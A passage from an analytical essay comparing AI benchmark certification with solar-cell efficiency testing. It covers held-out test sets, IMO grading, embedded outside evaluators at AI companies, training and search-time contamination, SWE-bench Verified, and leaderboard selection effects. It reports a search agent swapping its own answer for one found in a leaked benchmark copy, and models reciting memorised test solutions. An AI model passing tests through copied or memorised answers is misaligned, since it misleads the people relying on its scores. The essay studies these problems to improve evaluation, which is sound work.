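Epoch's remedy was to set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If having the solutions gave a model a large advantage, it would score much higher on the other problems than on these. But the set is too small to detect a modest advantage. For a model that solves 25% of the problems, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50), or 6.1 points, on the 50 held-back problems and 2.7 points on the other 250. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(6.1² + 2.7²), or 6.7 points, so it would have to exceed about 13 points to be distinguishable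 from chance.

Photovoltaics has conflicts of interest too. Fraunhofer made and measured the most efficient cell in the efficiency tables, but a footnote beside the entry discloses this. With FrontierMath, most readers saw the score before they could learn who had paid for the test.

### Two gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed the same result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but had their models' proofs graded in different ways. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points. Three former Olympiad medallists recruited by OpenAI had marked each proof separately and then agreed on the scores. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also earned 35 points. The Olympiad's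 own coordinators had marked the Gemini model's proofs by the criteria they used for the students.

The threshold for a gold medal that year was 35, so losing a single point would have turned either result into silver. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that nobody could properly claim a medal without the organisers' marking guidelines, which outsiders didn't have. His objection to the medal claim is fair, but it is weaker as an objection to the mathematics, because OpenAI published its proofs and any competent mathematician could check them. Readers can't check most benchmark results this way, because they see only a score, such as 88%, and not the model's answers.

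The organisers confirmed Google's 35 points, but said they could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation a model had used or whether humans had helped. Google said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. The certification therefore covers only the answers, whereas a solar test centre also controls the conditions of the test, as does the ARC Prize Foundation when it runs a model itself.

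### Which model took the test?

A solar cell is a physical object, so a company can send it to a second laboratory, and the first laboratory can measure it again a year later. When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, testers have a much harder time confirming that they are measuring the same model. The developer can change its weights, hidden instructions, safeguards or the amount of computation it gets while keeping the same name, as OpenAI did with o3 before releasing it.

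A model with fixed weights can behave differently from one supplier to another. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University compared 31 commercially hosted copies of Meta's open Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that eleven gave measurably different answers. One common reason is quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and money.

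A developer could also give a known tester a better version of its model than ordinary customers get. Artificial Analysis has said that it guards against this by opening accounts under other names and repeating its tests from them. This would expose a substitution only if it changed the score by more than the ordinary variation between runs.

Three kinds of evidence can tie a score to a particular model:

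| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot: a dated version that the developer promises not to change | Another tester can ask for the same version and see whether the score holds | Whether the developer keeps the promise, and what happens once it withdraws the version |
| Open weights | Anyone can check that two copies are identical | Differences in the software and hardware that run them |
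| Signed record | Who issued the record, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the score is right, and whether customers get the same model |

A model with open weights is the closest equivalent to a solar cell shipped to a testing laboratory. A tester can compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the file changes. If two laboratories get the same hash, they have the same weights. The file also doesn't deteriorate in transit, unlike the perovskite cells in Tobe and colleagues' round robin.

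For a closed model, the developer could put the hash in a signed record on the day of the test. If it later presented different weights as the tested ones, it would contradict that record, but only someone with access to the weights could detect this. An outsider would still not know which weights the developer was using to serve customers. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a similar versioned record, in a standard format, to accompany each AI system. Theirs covers bias, energy use and the origin of the training data, but the same format could hold benchmark scores.

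In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, Britain and the EU, published advice for outside testers on these problems. Its *Best Practice* recommends recording the model's version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code, every setting, and whether the safeguards were on. Testers should also keep complete logs and report the uncertainty of their results. To detect a badly hosted copy, they should check that their results roughly match the developer's published scores.

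The network also recommends that testers, who often adjust their prompts until a model does well, not do this on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the result. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave about 50 of the 198 questions, and the standard error for a model that scores 85% would double from 2.5 to 5 points. On a test this small, most testers would do better to fix the prompt in advance and use every question.

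### Outsiders with an office in the company

Someone inside an AI company could check which weights it tested and which it released. Since August 2026, a few outsiders have been in a similar position, although they mainly examine safety.

Anthropic described one such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It gave a team from METR "employee-like access", including company laptops, office space and internal tools for six people. Sizov (2026) quotes the terms for publication in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"). Anthropic can't veto a report, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether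 it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors.

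According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the assessment but used free computing from Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR did its own analysis, but much of it relied on Anthropic's measurements, much as if a solar test laboratory had reviewed a manufacturer's records without testing the cell itself.

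OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, the safety research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use several OpenAI models, including at least one unreleased model. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.

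Apollo's larger team of six people will spend four months at OpenAI and may explain publicly what they were unable to examine, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under further conditions quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But the conditions also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way.

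Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says much the same about its own access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

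Some critics doubt that such assessors can be independent at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

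The point about authority is hard to dispute. The point about social ties would also apply to photovoltaics, where the people who make, measure and rank record cells have known each other for decades. But a second laboratory can measure a disputed cell, while outsiders cannot repeat an AI assessment that depends on confidential records. The assessors' independence therefore matters more in AI and is harder to demonstrate.

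These assessments also serve a different purpose from a benchmark record. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release, even though some of the worst risks arise earlier. The final version is, however, the right one to test when certifying a score, provided that customers get the same model.

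### Accreditation and the law

Nobody appears to accredit laboratories specifically to measure what leading AI models can do. Accredited auditors do certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but that certificate does not show whether a benchmark score is correct. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were not yet any standards for what embedded assessors should have access to or how they should report, nor any settled way to fund them. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. That will make its terms easier to compare with other assessors', but disclosing them does not test its competence.

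A few governments have started working on accreditation. Schwab and colleagues found the most explicit scheme in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, where the data protection commissioner can accredit bodies that certify AI systems. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and Singapore has proposed accreditation as an eventual step. The international network's advice on how to run tests does not set up a way to decide who is fit to run them.

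Most rules on evaluating AI leave companies to test their own systems. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China, where companies build most of the leading models. They found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, spread across sixteen jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party. Some provisions are in both groups because they offer a choice.

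Only six of the 136 are binding law, and only two of those require the company that built a model to evaluate it. One is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous behaviour. The other is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. (According to the paper's abstract, no such requirement exists outside the EU, but this contradicts the paper's own count.) Even the EU rule lets developers do the testing themselves.

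The provisions also rarely state what a model has to achieve. Most name a kind of test, such as safety testing, without giving a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure. Two outside testers could both follow the provisions and still produce results that nobody could compare.

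## What happens when the test was in the training data?

An independent tester can correct a developer's mistakes in running a benchmark. Training data contamination is harder to correct because it affects the model itself rather than how the test is run. An outsider who carefully repeats the test gets the same inflated score, and the matching results make that score look more trustworthy than it is.

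Solar cell testing has no close equivalent to training a model on the test questions. The standard spectrum is public, and a manufacturer can design a cell for it, for example by adjusting the layers of a multijunction cell until they produce equal currents under that light. The cell may lose part of its advantage in redder evening light, but it does produce the extra electricity under the standard spectrum. A model that has memorised an answer, by contrast, does no better than before on a new question of the same difficulty.

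### How much can memorised answers raise a score?

Suppose that a model would correctly answer a share p of a benchmark's questions without any leak. A share c of the questions leaked into its training data, and the model recalls the answers to a share r of those. Recall helps only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong, which are a share 1 − p of the total, so

observed score = p + c × r × (1 − p)

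A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 300 questions right on a 500-question benchmark. If a quarter of the questions (125) leaked into its training data and it memorized the answers to 80% of those, it would get those 100 right. It would have got 60 of them right anyway, so it gains 40 and scores 340 out of 500, or 68%. It would then rank above a model with a true accuracy of 65% that had not trained on any of the questions.

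With the same leak, weaker models gain more:

| True accuracy | Score with the leak | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points |

The leak removes a fifth of the wrong answers in every row. Strong models gain little, but the gaps between them are also small, so a 2-point gain can change the order at the top of a leaderboard.

The formula's assumption that leaked questions are as hard as the rest is doubtful. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easy competition-programming problems were more likely than hard ones to have a near-copy in training data. A model would probably have solved many of the easy problems anyway, which makes the true gain smaller than the formula's estimate. The share recalled also varies between models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026)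 cites evidence that contamination inflates the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones.

### How the answers get in

Developers train models on much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks. Usually nobody outside the company can check what the training data contained, but the developers of Olmo 3 publish theirs. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. Olmo's openness made the discovery possible, so the discovery isn't a fair reason to consider Olmo worse than other models.

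Some models reproduce problems from a test, which is evidence that the test was in their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that testers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base one problem from HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 programming problems. The model answered it, then wrote out the next problems in the set, in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 15 HumanEval problems (9.1%), and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 11 (6.7%). These are minimum figures because only complete matches counted.

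Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data still leaves rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They found at least one in Olmo 3's training data for 76% of the problems they took from the programming site Codeforces, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP result is hardly surprising. One exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will include.

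To test whether such duplicates matter, the team trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the training set, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. The team then tried a smaller dose on three models, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworked puzzles. Those models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unleaked half than models trained without the puzzles. For Olmo 3, the gap was partly due to the comparison model getting worse during training.

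So a leak can also raise the score on questions that never leaked, an effect the formula ignores. This makes the comparison with solar cells closer, because the training suited the models to one style of puzzle, much as a cell can be designed for one spectrum. But the standard spectrum approximates the light that solar panels work in, while few people need a model that solves MuSR puzzles.

It is less clear how far such gains extend beyond the benchmark. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because it was barely better than guessing on them. But training on reworked MBPP exercises raised its HumanEval score from 55% to 67%. Some of that gain is presumably ordinary programming skill, and practising for a test is not clearly distinct from learning the subject.

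When a benchmark is built from real work, the solutions were often public before the benchmark existed. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models as sources of contamination. A developer who trains on another model's output can therefore pick up that model's contamination without using the benchmark.

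### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can look up the answers during a test, even if the test wasn't in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues logged the pages that three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved while working on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark, with answers, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. One agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

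When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the whole score fell by only half a point. They also found that search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from the site.

The problem is worse for old benchmarks that many websites have copied. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams, but for only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

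Wang and colleagues estimate the resulting inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They seem to have compared the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions with its 20.8% on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a benchmark. The estimate is shaky because the standard error on 77 questions is 4.6 points, which is larger than the difference between the two scores. The agent also found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points.

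Testers can prevent most looking up of answers during a test by cutting off internet access, as NVIDIA did for its coding tests in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). They can't do this when the benchmark measures web search. For those benchmarks, *Glasseek* (2026) recommends blocking known sources of answers, but a blocklist doesn't cover copies that nobody has noticed.

### Three ways to look for contamination

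Developers usually search their training data for text that overlaps with benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for any eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in both a training document and a question. The developers checked 208 benchmarks and removed the matching documents for the 18 on which they reported results. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched.

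That percentage is a poor measure of how many questions leaked, because one document is enough to leak a question and a billion documents at that rate would include 260,000 matches. The K2-Horizon developers also acknowledge that their search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tried seven filters, including reconstructions of ones that OpenAI and Anthropic have used, on the semantic duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all seven together removed 11% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

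Outsiders who can't see the training data can ask the model for details it could have learned only from the benchmark, such as the rest of a question after its first few words. A correct, specific reply is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. A failure proves little, because a model may benefit from having trained on a question without being able to recite it. Other methods look for unusual confidence on benchmark questions, but *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that further training can hide those signs.

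The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty, then compare the scores. Like the EQE cross-check for solar cells, this gives a second measurement that should agree with the first. The score on the new questions also estimates p, the true accuracy. If a model scores 68% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, then c × r is 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 0.2.

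*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, with questions about facts from the last 90 days, which a model can't have learned in training. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, people took about as long on the new questions as on the old ones and solved a similar number, but models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new ones.

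Contamination probably explains only part of this gap. A model may have learned an older fact from a newspaper article, which is knowledge rather than contamination. Recent facts may also be harder to find online.

A small set of fresh questions won't detect a moderate leak. For an 8-point gap between the old and new sets to exceed two standard errors, each set would need about 290 questions. Fresh questions are expensive to write, and matching them to the difficulty of the old ones is even harder.

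### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of contamination in a major benchmark. When OpenAI created it in August 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 software problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 they judged sound. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same.

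The highest score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
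|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the description doesn't mention, such as a function with a particular name | 35.5% |
| The tests check features that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with. But the 82 flawed tasks are still 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

These flaws helped to expose the contamination. A model should rarely pass a test that demands a detail missing from the task description unless it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. Those 31 tasks are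 worth 6.2 points, about as much as the improvement over the previous six months, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, solution and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. For the strongest cases, another AI model checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much. All three models reproduced the original solution or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

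This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model recalled, so nobody can assign values to c and r. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the question, since the 80.9% matched the score of a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5. But it published evidence against its own model as well as the others.

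OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its probing had found fewer leaks there and no model had reproduced a complete solution. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Other organisations continued to use SWE-bench Verified. NVIDIA reported scores on it in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed" but still describes the 484 tasks that Epoch runs. The compilers of the solar efficiency tables can drop a class of results from the next edition, but no one has that power over an AI benchmark.

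### An audit that couldn't settle the question

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (October 2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues examined nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on public benchmarks. For each setup, they judged whether answers could reach the model through its training data, searches during the test, or the harness, for example in a prompt that included the reference solution.

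| Route | Open | Partly open | Unknown | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Search during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues classed none of the 27 routes as closed, but they required complete evidence to call a route closed, so a missing record could never count in a benchmark's favour. They confirmed a leak in four of the nine setups, each time through the harness. These leaks are the easiest to fix, since whoever maintains the harness can remove the answers.

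The team then tested for memorisation on SWE-bench Verified. They paired 199 of its tasks with other bug fixes of similar date and size from the same software projects. They gave a model the project's name and a description of the bug, and asked it to name up to three files that the fix had changed. A model that had memorised the benchmark should do better on the benchmark's tasks than on the others.

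In 98 pairs, at least one description gave away the name of a file. Yang and colleagues discarded those, along with a pair in which both fixes concerned the same bug, and used the remaining 100:

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Matched tasks | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10.0 points | −3.0 to +23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7.0 points | −7.0 to +21.0 |

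Both gaps point towards memorisation, but both intervals include zero, and the result is also compatible with a very large effect.

Adding pairs would help only until the benchmark ran out of tasks. Distinguishing a 10-point gap from zero would take about 170 pairs, but a 3-point gap would take almost 1,900, nearly four times the number of tasks in the benchmark.

Even a clear gap would be open to dispute. OpenAI's reviewers selected the benchmark's tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which may make the right files easier to find. The matched fixes were also public, so the models may have memorised some of them, which would hide part of the effect.

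Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the code of each fix. Their scoring program flagged three answers as reproductions, but human reviewers agreed with only one of those and identified four others that the program had missed. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from this test. Without the human review, they might have reported that models hardly ever reproduce solutions.

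### Do private test sets solve the problem?

Contamination is hard to measure afterwards, so the main remedy is to prevent it with a private test set, whose questions are withheld from the public and, as far as possible, from developers. Questions that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen can't be in the training data. This protection is strongest before the first test, because every run on a developer's servers exposes the questions to the developer in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* points out.

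The tester can withhold the answers and do the grading, as *DEP* (2026) proposes. This prevents accidental leaks of the answer key, but a determined developer can still pay experts to answer the questions or use the best answers from a stronger model. After a single run, c for the developer's next model could in principle be as high as 1.

Contracts can forbid the developer to keep the questions. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents that operate a screen protect private data. Under its rules, the organisers run the private part of the test only if the provider gives an adequate promise that it won't retain the data or will restrict its use. They publish only overall scores and record the versions of the model, the prompts and the scoring program. A contract gives a company good reason to be careful, but a tester would find it hard to prove a breach.

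The tester could remove the risk by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. *Double Blind Evals* therefore proposes a test in which neither side sees the other's secret. As a precedent, MLCommons has tested encrypted medical-imaging models inside a protected part of Google's cloud.

Another approach is to replace questions regularly. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers retire a fixed share of the questions in each round, publish them and never use them for scores again. Suppose a tester replaces a quarter of 500 questions each time, and a developer has secretly trained on all the old ones. If the developer's next model recalls the answers to 80% of the old questions and has a true accuracy of 60% on the rest, it would score 92% on the 375 old questions and 60%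 on the 125 new ones, or 84% overall. The overall score would be 24 points too high, but the 32-point gap between old and new questions would be about seven times its standard error. Partial renewal therefore does little to keep the overall score accurate, but it is a good way to detect contamination if the tester reports old and new questions separately.

Using every question only once would reduce c to zero, unless the new questions resemble older ones too closely. But experts would have to write a complete new test for each round, and models from different rounds would answer different questions, so an easier set could look like progress. For two models that each score about 85% on different sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. The tester could correct for differences in difficulty by running older models on the new set, but only while their developers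 still offer them. Even without any leak, a developer allowed to enter many models can gain by publishing only the best result.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find bad questions. OpenAI's reviewers found 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks, tests and solutions. If another organisation had kept the same benchmark private, outsiders would have seen only that scores had stalled near 80%, and might have blamed the models. Wohnig and colleagues warn that private benchmarks shift authority to their curators, who alone control access, updates and scoring.

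One proposal is for testers to publish a hash of the questions and answers before the test and reveal a random selection later. Outsiders could then check the revealed questions for mistakes and confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results. But by then developers would have announced their scores and customers would have acted on them. A solar test centre doesn't have to choose between secrecy and outside checks, because it can publish every detail of its method without making the next measurement less reliable.

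## Can an accurate measurement still produce a misleading record?

A test centre can measure a solar cell accurately and readers can still get the wrong idea of what the manufacturer produces, because the manufacturer chose which cell to send. AI developers also choose which version of a model to release. Their choice distorts the record more, because chance affects a benchmark score more than it affects the measurement of a cell.

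### The best cell out of a hundred

Researchers call their best device a champion cell. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 cells whose true efficiencies average 26.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and measures each one with a random error of 0.1 points. On average, the highest reading will be about 28.0%, or 1.3 points above the mean. Measurement error accounts for only about 0.05 points of that gap. The champion really is better than the other cells, but a customer who expected 28% from every cell would be misled.

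If the laboratory then sends only this cell to a test centre, even the 0.05 points disappear. The centre measures the cell again, and its chance errors are independent of the ones that helped the cell come first.

### How much can a developer gain by luck?

An AI developer often ends up with several candidate versions of a model that differ in the last stages of training, and can run a benchmark on all of them. If k versions are equally good and their chance errors are independent, the highest score will on average exceed the true score by

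expected gain = σ × m_k

Here σ is the standard error of a single score, and m_k is the average highest value among k random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a true score of 85% on 198 questions, σ is about 2.5 points (2.54 before rounding):

| Versions tested (k) | m_k | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.9 points |
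| 27 | 2.00 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.4 points |

Real versions differ in quality, so the top score also tends to come from a better model. Luck accounts for a share σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average version, where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores. If τ equals σ, the best of ten versions scores about 5.5 points above the average, and half of that lead comes from better quality. For the 100 solar cells, luck accounts for only 4% of the lead.

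Versions of the same model also tend to get the same questions right, which reduces the gain. If ρ is the correlation between their chance errors, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.56, ten equally good versions would yield a gain of 2.6 points instead of 3.9.

A solar test centre would remove this gain, but an outside tester who reruns the winning version on the same questions would not. A version that won because those 198 questions suited it will do well on them again. The tester would need new questions to find out how good it really is.

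### Could cell makers try several test centres?

In principle, a manufacturer could gain in a similar way by sending one cell to several test centres and submitting only the best certificate. The uncertainty of LONGi's 27.8% cell is ±0.4 points. If that is a 95% range, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the best of three independent measurements would be too high by an average of 0.17 points (0.85 × 0.2). LONGi's last two silicon records improved on the previous ones by 0.1 and 0.2 points, so this could be enough to create a record. For the 26.9% perovskite cell, whose uncertainty is twice as large, the gain would be 0.34 points.

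This is harder than testing ten versions of a model because there are fewer than a dozen recognised test centres, a measurement can take weeks, and perovskite cells may deteriorate on the way. Most of the compilers of the efficiency tables also work for institutions that run test centres, so one of them might well know about a rejected certificate.

Measuring a cell several times does no harm if the maker publishes all the results. The average of three independent measurements would have a standard error of only 0.12 points.

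### Private versions on the Arena

The Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

In spring 2025, Meta entered a variant of its Llama 4 model in the Arena. The Arena's operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this variant to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The abstract of the paper's conference version adds that the variant made public took second place, though it no longer names Meta.

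Singh and colleagues also counted ten private versions from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could see how its private versions scored and drop any of them without the public knowing.

To measure the effect of luck, the team entered two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere in the Arena. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the paper's authors had a stake in the outcome because they work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained that its models appeared there too rarely.

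LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly replies that the ratings of the identical copies agree within their uncertainty. Each rating was uncertain by about 21 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the developer decides which rating to keep, and with errors this large, entering a second identical copy and keeping the higher rating gains about 6 points on average.

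The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points for 20. The operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended entirely on the variation Singh and colleagues had assumed between versions. They also said that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's job. In the operators' own simulation, a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes gained about 11 points.

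The formula supports the operators' claim. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 13. A 13-point lead means winning only 52% of comparisons, but it can still move a model up several places on a leaderboard where four models fall within 17 points.

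The operators also point out that new votes keep arriving after a release, so the effect of luck fades, which doesn't happen on a benchmark with fixed questions. Their first reply to the paper was less convincing. They stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, but as Willison objected, a developer can still test dozens of models and release whichever scored best.

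Some of the rules have since changed. In their response, the operators promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to every model tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. If the old votes still count towards the rating, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would halve the lucky gain. The operators also publish a list of retired models, and have kept a log of changes to their methods since July 2025.

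Developers can still test several versions, and the Arena still gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The policy contains neither rule. The April version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), was much the same, so the operators seem to have settled on labelling new scores instead of restricting private tests.

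### Which leads survive hidden selection?

Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tested, so they can't subtract the gain expected from picking the best one. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculated how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being good evidence of a better model.

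Yang and Chen studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 394 cases, a model ranked directly above one from another organisation. Even if the developer had tested only one version, a lead would have to exceed about 1.65 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only three of the 394 leads did, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

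A lead of a single place was almost never evidence that a model was better than the one below it. The ranking as a whole is still useful, because neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to be close together, and a model 100 places higher may well be better.

Hidden selection raises the threshold further. Yang and Chen used 27 versions as their example, a number they took from Meta's tests on the Arena, not from this leaderboard:

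| Versions tested | Correlation between versions | Lead needed, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not applicable | 1.65 |
| 27 | 0.86 | 2.31 |
| 27 | 0.71 | 2.54 |
| 27 | 0.56 | 2.68 |
| 27 | 0.42 | 2.77 |
| 27 | no assumption | 2.90 |

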